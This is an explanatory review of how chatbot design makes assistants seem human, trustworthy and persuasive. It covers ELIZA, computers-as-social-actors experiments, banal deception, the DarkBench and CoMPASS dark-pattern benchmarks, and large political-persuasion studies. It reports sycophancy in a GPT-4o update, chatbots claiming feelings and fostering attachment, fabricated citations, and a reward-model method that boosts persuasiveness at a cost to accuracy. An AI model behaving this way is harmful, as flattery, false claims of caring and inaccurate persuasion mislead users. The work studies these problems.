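# Deceptive design in conversational agents: how chatbots are made to seem natural, persuasive and trustworthy

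## What chatbots are, how they can mislead, and how influence is measured

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that converses with people in text or speech. Examples include ChatGPT, the help window on a bank's website and the voice assistant in a kitchen speaker. Most new chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Designers choose whether a chatbot has a name, how warm it sounds and what it brings up next. Some of these choices may affect how much people believe a chatbot or follow its suggestions. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and whether it is a problem. Some hold that human-like design is deceptive in itself. Others think chatbots persuade mostly by supplying information, so human-like features matter little. Still others point out that human-like design helps some users.

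### From language model to product

Development starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Human writing is full of characters, so the resulting "base model" can continue a text in the manner of many different people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a theory from the AI company Anthropic, holds that later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the "Assistant", and that users are in effect talking to that character. If this is right, some of a chatbot's human manner is present before designers try to add it.

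The later stage is post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Developers first train the base model on good example replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply, and somebody has to choose how much each one counts. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other parts. Each change had looked good separately, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

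Designers can also change a chatbot without retraining its model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in the company's Claude apps supplies current facts and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics objectively. OpenAI's first repair to its sycophantic model was to edit the system prompt. Memory stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. In voice products, designers choose the voice, its pace and its pauses. They also design the interface, including its buttons, suggested questions and notifications.

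A chatbot's warmth can come from several sources, possibly without anyone having chosen it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (Zinke-Wehlmann, 2026), a review of 28 studies, concludes that deceptive patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests) can emerge in chatbots without malicious intent.

### ELIZA

A program can seem understanding with very little of this machinery. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes as the first program designed explicitly for interactions with humans. People typed to it on a remote typewriter, and it typed back.

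In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) fully explained how his program produces replies. It scans a sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. A rule attached to that keyword cuts the sentence into pieces, and a second rule builds a reply from them. For example, given "It seems that you hate me", the first rule looks for "you" with "me" somewhere after it and produces four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The second rule inserts only the third piece into a stock phrase, giving "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other words in place of "hate" the same way. When it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

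Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption, and the insight and background knowledge that go with it, come from the patient.

The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading understanding into a program's output. It is a standard case of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, and of what the media scholar Simone Natale calls banal deception. The best-known evidence for it is anecdotal. Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program alone, and ten years later he wrote that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite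 normal people". The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed behaviour that seemed less like delusion. Many users avoided questions they knew would make the program talk nonsense, because they wanted to keep the illusion going.

### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, two Stanford researchers went beyond anecdotes about how people treat computers and tested it in experiments. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, took known findings about how people treat each other and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. This line of research is called "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA).

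Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. Twenty-two volunteers, all experienced computer users, individually used a text-only computer that presented twenty facts, tested them, and then displayed a message praising its own performance. Half the volunteers rated the session on the same computer and half on a different one across the room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on twenty of the questionnaire's twenty-two adjectives. Afterwards, they all denied having been polite to a computer.

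Reeves and Nass rejected the explanation that people were being polite to the programmer. The volunteers who used two machines assumed that one programmer was behind both, so politeness to the programmer should have raised both sets of ratings. A version with recorded voices produced the same pattern as the text version and no stronger social response, an early hint that a voice may add less than designers expect.

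The result did not hold when the experiment was repeated on desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested 132 people, compared with ten per group in the version published in 1994. The original ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one, while the new ratings averaged 5.7 on both. A study of this size could miss a slight politeness effect, but it would be very unlikely to miss one as large as the original. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially only to technology that is still novel. She also allows that people may have been polite to both computers because they now assume that all computers share data. Both new averages are close to the original "polite" average, which fits the second explanation, but the comparison is shaky because the ratings come from different countries and were collected thirty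 years apart.

It is unclear what this implies for current chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the CASA effect to hold for them, since they are still new and give off far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not a finding. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments mostly involved single sessions with simple machines that kept no record of the user, so they could not show what personalisation adds. Even in the older research, people did not treat computers and humans identically. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human than a computer one. The 1990s work shows that people can slip into social habits with a machine, but not that they always do, or that they believe the machine more when it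 happens.

### Four design levers

A design lever is a feature that a designer can change and that may alter how far users believe, trust or obey a chatbot.

| Lever | What it means | Everyday example | Where a designer can set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like speech | Writing or speaking with human-like cues, such as a name, informal wording, a pause or a warm voice | "Emma", a bank's chatbot, writes "Hmm, let me look into that for you" | Post-training, system prompt, speech output |
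| Topic suggestion | Choosing what the conversation turns to next | After a question about headaches, a chatbot offers to list some supplements | Post-training, system prompt, interface |
| Adaptive learning | Changing behaviour using data about one user, or about what has worked on many users | A travel assistant remembers that a customer worries about money and puts the cheap hotels first | Memory, reward signals |
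| Cross-cultural naturalness | Sounding like a native speaker and a familiar social partner in the user's own language and culture | A voice assistant in Munich greets people the Bavarian way and uses the formal "Sie" | Training data, post-training, speech output |

This is a working division, and real products combine the four levers. A companion app uses all four in one sentence when it greets someone in their own dialect and asks, in a concerned voice, how yesterday's job interview went. Even ELIZA mixed them. "Tell me more about your family" suggests a topic in a therapist's manner, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English.

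### Seeming human, being trusted, changing minds

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her mortgage. She may feel that it understands her (anthropomorphism), judge it dependable (trust) and copy its figures into a form without checking them (reliance). She may also form a new opinion of fixed rates (belief change) and then sign a contract (behaviour). One of these often occurs without the others, so they are not steps in a single process. Many drivers, for example, rely on a satnav without seeing it as human-like.

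Anthropomorphism has several dimensions. *The right kind of human-like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026, *Human-Machine Communication*) used responses from 373 participants to develop a measure of how human-like people perceive text chatbots to be. It distinguishes appearance, capacity and personality. Capacity includes the capacity to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think, and personality includes competence, warmth and morality. A user could rate a chatbot as an excellent communicator that feels nothing. When a study reports that a design made its chatbot "more human-like", it matters a lot which of these perceptions increased.

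Adding human-like cues to a chatbot does not reliably make it seem more human. The experiments in *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* found that nonverbal cues made a chatbot seem less human when used alone, but more human when combined with verbal cues or a human identity. Researchers also need to ask people how human a chatbot seems to them. In a pilot study with three chatbots, *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* found that automated scores of human-likeness poorly matched users' perceptions.

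The link between human-likeness and trust is also uncertain. A University of Florida summary of consumer research reports that people who find a company's chatbot more human also trust the company more. This is only a correlation, and a company that pays for a good chatbot may well deserve more trust for other reasons. The thesis *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, which compared robots, chatbots and voice assistants, suggests that trust may depend less on an agent's human-like traits than on how well it performs.

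The best evidence of a gap concerns belief and behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to thousands of UK adults about real petitions. The conversations shifted opinions and got people to sign, but the versions that shifted opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in one study and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate link. The gap is more believable, though, because opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did.

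### What "8 percentage points" means

Studies of persuasion usually report a persuasive effect, the difference in average opinion between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. In an invented example, two thousand people rate their support for banning cars from a city centre, from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for the ban or one that talks about cooking. Everyone then rates the ban again.

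| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat arguing for the ban | 48 | 59 | +11 |
| Chat about cooking | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 11 − 3 = 8 percentage points (pp). We subtract the control group's 3 points because people's answers shift a little even without persuasion, perhaps just from answering the same question twice. Comparing only the final scores would give 59 − 53 = 6, which is too low here because the first group happened to start 2 points behind. Researchers often make this correction with a statistical model instead of subtraction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, adjusts for each person's earlier opinion and compares persuasive chats with a chat about a non-political topic.

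When opinions are measured on a scale, an effect of 8 pp is an average shift. Everyone could have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten by 80, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their minds. With a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference in how many people per hundred said yes. If 20% of the control group sign a petition and 28% of the other group do, the effect is eight extra signatures per hundred people.

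### What an experiment can say about one lever

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the chat they receive, so a difference beyond chance must come from the chat. But the 8 pp above is the effect of the whole conversation, including its arguments, so it doesn't show whether a friendly tone helped. To find that out, researchers need to compare two persuasive chatbots that differ only in tone. If the plain one has an effect of 7 pp and the friendly one 8 pp, the friendly tone added 1 pp.

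Keeping everything else equal is hard because a model instructed to be friendly may also write longer replies or make fewer factual claims. Detecting small differences also takes many participants. The required sample grows with the square of the desired precision, so detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes roughly 64 times as many people as detecting one of 8 points. A small study that finds no effect of tone therefore hasn't shown that tone has no effect. Cues also interact, as the nonverbal ones did, so a result for one cue may not hold when another changes. Researchers can check this by testing all the combinations, but that requires an even larger sample.

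Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part and talked to the AI for about seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to persuading people there may be getting them to engage in the first place. A warm manner that adds nothing within one conversation could still matter if it keeps people coming back, and a single paid session would not show that effect.

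## The view that human-like design is deceptive in itself

Some critics think that a chatbot built to seem human deceives people even if it never changes an opinion or sells anything. They would call a friendly tone deceptive even if an experiment found that it had no persuasive effect, because it gives users a false idea of what they are talking to.

### The argument

*Chatbots Are Not People*, a report from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues at length that human-like design is deceptive in itself. It starts from people's tendency, which ELIZA exposed, to infer a mind from fluent conversation. This inference was safe until recently, because only people could keep up a conversation, but now it is often wrong. Replika, which sells companion chatbots, told Reuters that it heard almost every day from users who believed their companion was sentient.

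Public Citizen argues that companies know about this habit and design for it. Its list of features that encourage the mistake includes the word "I", chat windows that look like messaging apps, "um" and "uh", voices with an age and an accent, faces, opinions and personal anecdotes. Companies could remove any of them. A model may pick up much of its human manner from its training text, without anyone adding it, but Public Citizen responds that models pick up abuse from the same text, and companies pay people to reduce that.

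The next premise is that nothing in the machine corresponds to the wording. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, take the case of Claude telling a lonely user "I'm here for you". In their view the system doesn't feel, understand or care, so the sentence describes a relationship that doesn't exist. They call the result "affective misinformation". The user ends up with a false belief about being cared for, though the chatbot may have made no factual error. Suppose a man asks about a mole and gets sound medical advice that begins "I was so worried when I read this". He comes away with the false belief that the chatbot worried about him.

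To see how common such features are, Bhat held ten conversations with each of six chatbots in early 2025, using the same prompts each time. Bhat and Long report warm, affirming language across the systems, and say that Replika and Character.AI sometimes replied warmly to talk of violence. These findings rest on one person's reading of sixty conversations, and the study did not measure what users believe. One of the examples is also weak. Language models produce text piece by piece, and many interfaces show the pieces as they arrive, but Bhat and Long treat gradually appearing text as a pretence of thinking because they believe the full reply exists almost at once.

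### Banal deception

Simone Natale's theory of banal deception extends the argument beyond machines that pass for human. Natale (2021) begins *Deceitful Media* with a 2018 demonstration in which Google Duplex phoned a hair salon. The program's voice paused and hesitated, and the employee took the booking, apparently believing that the caller was a person. Commentators argued over whether this was deceitful and whether Google had staged it. Natale thinks they missed the more important point, that even an assistant nobody mistakes for a human depends on deception. He compares its designers to painters, who use what they know about eyesight to create the illusion of depth on a flat canvas.

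Banal deception, as Natale defines it, has five characteristics. It is ordinary. Siri's users, for example, wondered whether Siri made them lazy, not whether it had a mind. It is useful to the people deceived, because a voice assistant they can treat socially is easier to fit into a household. People are oblivious to it, meaning they don't think of it as deception, though they may knowingly play along when they wish Alexa goodnight. It has "low definition", meaning that a bare voice or a line of text leaves the user to imagine the rest. Finally, designers build it in, based on their idea of the expected user. Natale says "deception" rather than "illusion" because "illusion" would leave out the designers' role.

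The point about low definition is a problem for Public Citizen's argument. If people project most onto systems that show them least, removing the face and the voice may not help much, since people projected onto ELIZA, which had neither.

Natale also doesn't think that banal deception is wrong in itself, although he considers human-like design inherently deceptive. He regards a companion chatbot's endearing manner as harmless in itself, but much less innocent once the company uses the owner's affection to influence their politics. Luria (2025), a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, goes further in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*. She wants companies to remove the illusions of personality and thought while people work out the risks.

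One objection is that Natale stretches the word "deception" to cover all perception. He replies that deception is a spectrum with fraud at one end, and that studying the mild cases helps explain the severe ones. His answer is useful to a historian of media but less so to a regulator, who needs to know which cases to act on. Natale (2025) has since argued that platform algorithms and AI are making banal deception more widespread.

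### What ChatGPT's users noticed

In *Deceptive AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi (2023) drew on Natale's book to describe three layers of deception around ChatGPT. The bottom layer, which they call bullshitting, is that the program makes statements without knowing whether they are true. When asked for references on the mathematics of lists, for example, it produced convincing books that did not exist. In the second layer, people exaggerate what ChatGPT can do, for sales or reputation. In the third, users deceive themselves into believing that it thinks and talks like a human, which both the exaggeration and the chat format encourage.

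Only the self-deception layer is mainly about human-like design. A made-up book title, for example, could mislead a reader just as easily in a plain list. A conversational style might make it more believable, but experiments would need to test this.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Natale's term explicitly in a follow-up, *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed twelve of them. In the survey, 54% had come across oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones. After receiving deceptive answers, 54% kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Half held its designers responsible and 10% blamed users. Nine of the twelve interviewees stressed that ChatGPT did not deceive on purpose, and one of them attributed its errors to "incompetence".

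These figures don't measure how common deception is, because the researchers admitted only people who said they had already met deceptive answers. They also reveal little about human-like design, because oversimplified or outdated answers are flaws in the information, and the survey did not ask whether people had wrongly believed that ChatGPT understood or cared about them. Such beliefs would have been hard to measure this way, since people who still hold a false belief can't report it as false. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) cites the survey as finding that language models exploit people's tendency to accept what they hear as true, but that idea comes from the theory in the survey paper's introduction, and the survey didn't test it.

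### From pushy notifications to claims of selfhood

Other researchers have tried to sort human-like behaviour into kinds, some worse than others. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, asked 80 smartphone users about times when they disliked how an automated system spoke to them. Eleven of these people then collected real notifications for a week and took part in interviews and workshops. The complaints included four manipulative tactics:

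- playing on emotions, for example with guilt or "I miss you"
- being pushy, by nagging or giving orders
- "mothering", or behaving like a concerned parent
- being passive-aggressive, for example by sounding annoyed at being ignored

Alberts and colleagues separate these from social blunders, where a designer meant well but misjudged the situation. An app might embarrass someone in public, express care that is obviously fake, or talk like a friend when that is inappropriate. The study shows that human-like wording can put people off, but not how often this happens, because it looked for bad experiences. Fake concern irritated participants because they saw through it, so it is hard to call it successful deception.

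*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) ranks systems by what they claim about themselves.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1 | Human-likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most products |
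| 2 | Human-likeness and goals of its own, with no correction | A fitness coach: "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Coaching or teaching that may not work otherwise |
| 3 | A self, with emotions, desires or a lasting identity | "I will miss you if you die" | Life-or-death cases, such as suicide intervention |

Babel and colleagues would require informed consent at every level, obtained through a conversation about the risks rather than a clause in the terms of use. They place Replika, which tells users it loves and misses them, at level 3.

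The levels depend on what the system claims, not on what the user believes. A vacuum cleaner that announced "I love to vacuum!" would move up to level 3, and adding that it was joking and that robots can't love would bring it back to level 1. This makes products easy to classify, but it assumes that the disclaimer corrects the false impression. If people still feel loved after the disclaimer, a level 1 product could mislead them as much as a level 3 one.

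Babel and colleagues say that claims of selfhood are, at present, "an explicit lie", which is hard to reconcile with their stated agnosticism about AI sentience. Their argument doesn't require certainty, though, because a company that doesn't know whether its product can miss anyone has no good grounds for letting it tell customers that it does.

### Counting dark patterns

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often language models produce manipulative replies. They defined six categories of dark pattern, wrote prompts meant to provoke each one, and used language models to generate more prompts in the same style, for a total of 660. They collected one reply to each prompt from fourteen models made by five companies, which gave 9,240 short conversations. Three of the fourteen models then judged whether the dark pattern was present in each conversation.

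| Category | What counts | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that it is a person or something other than a chatbot | 35% | 1–76% |
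| Brand bias | Favouring its own maker's products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

The overall average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). These figures are out of date, since all of the models are now several generations old. They are also easy to misread. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DarkBench found dark patterns in "roughly half of conversations" without mentioning that the prompts were designed to bring them out. The average doesn't measure how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use, and it would have been different if Kran and colleagues had chosen other categories.

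Only user retention and anthropomorphization bear directly on human-like design. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to build a friendship in 41% of replies but passed itself off as something other than a chatbot in 1%. It seems that a company can nearly eliminate outright false claims about what a chatbot is and leave much of its warmth in place.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) later reused DarkBench's categories, with GPT-4o as the judge. Other studies tested longer conversations, which DarkBench had not. AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues, covers fourteen behaviours over five turns, and *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) lists claims to sentience, emotions, desires and a personal history among these behaviours. For nine of the fourteen, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn, so a single-prompt test would miss many of them. *CogManip* (2026) tests for covert manipulation over several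 turns.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that consumers could use for free in April 2026. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, played four invented users, including a computer science student and a recently widowed retiree. Over at most twelve turns, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, depended on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control version, the user did none of this. Two judge models scored whether each reply in the 800 conversations resisted or encouraged the user. According to the main judge, six of the eight chatbots encouraged the user significantly more when the user did all three than in the control version.

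The size of this effect is uncertain. The two judges reached different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, and in 7 of those they disagreed about the direction. But both ranked the chatbots in the same order, and models from one company resembled each other more than they resembled a competitor's. Kran and colleagues had seen the same pattern in DarkBench. This supports Public Citizen's claim that the human-like manner is partly a company's choice, since an unavoidable by-product of language models would probably not vary so much by maker.

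These benchmarks mostly count what chatbots write. CogManip and CoMPASS used simulated users, so they did not test what real people come to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, did check their measurements in a study with 1,101 people. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that earlier work concentrates on models' performance at the expense of users' experience.

### Does deception need intent?

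The critics need to show that a human-like chatbot deceives people and doesn't only mislead them. An out-of-date bus timetable misleads people without deceiving them, whereas a car dealer who winds back the mileage does deceive them.

The intent to deceive is hard to find in the program. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, takes as its standard case strategic deception, in which a system misleads someone because it has worked out that this will promote a goal. It counts sycophancy and the imitation of errors in training data as more complicated cases. When a chatbot writes "I know how you feel" because people write it, this looks more like imitation than strategy. Zhan and colleagues accept that ChatGPT does not mislead on purpose.

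Natale looks for the intent to deceive in the designers. This fits Duplex well, because its designers chose to add the hesitations, but it fits less well when a chatbot's warm manner emerged from training without anyone intending it.

Other critics drop the requirement of intent. Alberts and colleagues define dark patterns regardless of intention, partly because intentions are rarely clear-cut. The philosopher Tarsney, as Babel and colleagues summarise him, calls an AI system deceptive if it leads users away from beliefs they would otherwise endorse. Babel and colleagues themselves define deception as a deliberate act, but inconsistently count unintentional human-like design as deception too. They call the designers' failure a "sin of omission", which suggests a better standard, that a company's guilt depends on what it knows about its users' misunderstandings and what it does next. A bus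 company that prints a wrong timetable by accident has made a mistake. If it finds out and keeps printing the timetable because confused passengers buy more tickets, the original lack of intent no longer excuses it.

Narwane and colleagues complicate this by arguing that users help to produce the deception, since they supply the social expectations that the chatbot plays on. They see a risk of a "responsibility gap", in which a learning system's behaviour outruns the usual rules of liability. They acknowledge that it may seem harsh to call users complicit, and hope that people who notice their own part can withdraw from it. But designers know about this tendency in advance, and a user in distress may not be able to withdraw. (Lawsuits over companion chatbots turn partly on this.)

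### Is a user deceived who knows it is a machine?

Luria concedes that most people already know they are not talking to a human, but argues that chatbots still act on people's brains automatically and create a sense of connection. Bhat and Long cite research in which middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging it was artificial.

A sceptic can answer that people can respond emotionally to something without believing anything false about it. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died. Natale's *Artificial intelligence and gullible humans* mentions NASA's Perseverance rover, whose Twitter account reported from Mars in the first person. Some people asked whether this was deceptive, but a follower who enjoyed the posts and knew that a press office wrote them held no false belief.

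The critics' best reply is that users need to know more than that they are talking to a machine. A pupil can know that ChatGPT is software and still wrongly think that it understands her or is on her side. Marchegiani, another philosopher whom Babel and colleagues summarise, argues that such beliefs lead people to apply social norms where they don't belong, even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Somebody might keep confiding in a companion app because it has "shared" its own troubles. That person is deceived in the everyday sense, and an "AI" label does not correct the mistake.

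A weaker reply is that people who recognise manipulative design still report being influenced by it, as *AI Watchdog* points out. That is a good reason to worry, but it isn't evidence of deception. A woman who knows that her language app can't miss her, but opens it because its message made her feel guilty, has been manipulated without holding a false belief. Alberts and colleagues avoid the term "deceptive patterns" because the tactics they describe need not deceive anyone.

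Luria thinks a companion chatbot could still offer emotional support without writing "I also feel that way sometimes", and that most chatbots could drop the well-timed "hmm" without becoming harder to use.

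## The view that chatbots persuade through information

Whether or not human-like design is deceptive in itself, people who worry about elections or sales pressure need to know what makes chatbots persuasive. One view is that chatbots persuade mostly by quickly giving many facts and arguments on whatever point the user raises, and that a name or a well-placed "hmm" adds little.

This view sits badly with an old idea in political psychology, that people defend the opinions of their own group and shrug off facts that threaten them. If that were right, a persuader would do better with stories, moral appeals or patient listening. But other researchers had found, before the chatbot experiments, that new information tends to move opinions in its own direction whatever people believed at the start. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction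 of the vote* draws a similar conclusion from two large chatbot studies, one about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and one about British political issues. (Dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories rely on facts too.)

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

For the British study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The abstract gives 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once. The supplement gives 42,357 separate people, still enough to measure effects of half a percentage point.

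Each participant received one of 707 policy statements, for example that Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated it on three 0–100 scales, explained their view in writing, chatted with a model for two to ten turns and then rated the statement again. The 19 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced. The models had instructions to argue for the statement without revealing that they were trying to persuade. In the second and third experiments, the control group chatted with GPT-4o about topics such as cats, working from home or iPhones.

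Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the effect of conversation was larger by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The GPT-4o figures are slightly inconsistent, since 2.94 points is 48% of the message's 6.1-point effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

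The gain may come from the social side of a chat, the number of facts presented, or the chatbot's ability to answer each person's own objection, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to present many more facts than fit in 200 words.

### Facts against stories and listening

Hackenburg and colleagues tested which kinds of argument work by randomly giving each model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others used techniques from human campaigners, such as telling stories, appealing to someone's moral values, pointing out that other people agree, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing. Under the information prompt, the model had to concentrate on facts and evidence.

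The information prompt had an average effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instructions. The next-best strategy beat the basic instructions by only 1.37 points, and deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instructions. Deep canvassing is probably the strategy closest to how a caring person listens, so its result counts against the view that chatbots persuade by seeming to care.

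Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. "Rail fares rose by 5% last year" would count as a claim, while "we owe it to our children" would not. GPT-4o's counts agreed well with two professional fact-checkers' counts on a sample of 198 messages. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 percentage points for each extra claim. If the claims caused the difference, ten more of them would move the average opinion by 3 points. Across all the versions tested, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

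The experiment randomly assigned the instructions each model received but not the number of claims it made, so the claims themselves may not be what persuaded people. A model that leads with evidence may also sound more confident, write longer replies or organise its case better. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77 across the eight strategies, but with so few strategies the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99.

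Personalisation added much less to persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others using details such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

The largest difference between company models came from post-training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. On the study's trend line, a hundredfold increase in the computing power behind a model would add 3.19 points. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions. The newer one made a great many claims when told to use information, but its manner may have changed as well, so its advantage can't be attributed entirely to facts.

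### How a reward model picked the replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply will work best. It worked like this:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, containing the first turn, the first two turns and so on.
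3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a partial conversation, how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict other things, such as the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which kept it from latching on to quirks in the data.
4. In the next experiment, each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment).
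5. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score. The same thing happened at every turn.

Suppose someone objects that free bus travel would cost too much. The chatbot drafts three replies, one expressing sympathy, one giving the cost per household and one asking which buses the person uses. If the reward model predicts that the cost figure will shift the person's opinion most, the system shows that reply and discards the others. The chatbot itself is unchanged, but people see only the replies predicted to be most persuasive.

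Choosing among candidate replies added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to the open models' average effect of 7.3 pp. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 pp to 9 pp, at least matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards. The companies' own models gained only 0.63 pp on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

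The reward model had no instruction to favour facts, yet the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation when it chose their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as support for the information view. The support is rather weak, because at 0.30 percentage points per claim, the extra claims would add about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the actual gain. That per-claim estimate is uncertain, and the reward model may have selected better claims as well as more of them. But it may also have selected for tone, and counting claims can't rule that out.

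### Why the persuasive versions were less accurate

A version of GPT-4o with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which counted as accurate. Its ratings matched the fact-checkers' fairly closely, although this was checked only on messages from one model. The more persuasive chatbot versions tended to be less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

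| Change to the chatbot | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open Llama models | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| Same models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 pp (no clear effect) | +4.89 pp |
| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of August 2024 version | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |
| Largest Llama model told to make things up as well as use information | −0.73 pp (no clear effect) | −2.51 pp |

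The study doesn't establish why accuracy fell. A likely reason is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in a short conversation runs out of facts it can state reliably and adds claims that only sound right. The reward model is easier to explain, because it was trained to predict people's reactions, with no penalty for false statements.

None of this proves that false claims persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, though the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the versions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so the errors look more like a by-product of saying a lot.

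A chatbot can be persuasive without being inaccurate. Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell when people pushed a given model to be more persuasive, as a campaign would. The combinations of model, instructions and training that looked most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points and produced 22.5 claims per conversation, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

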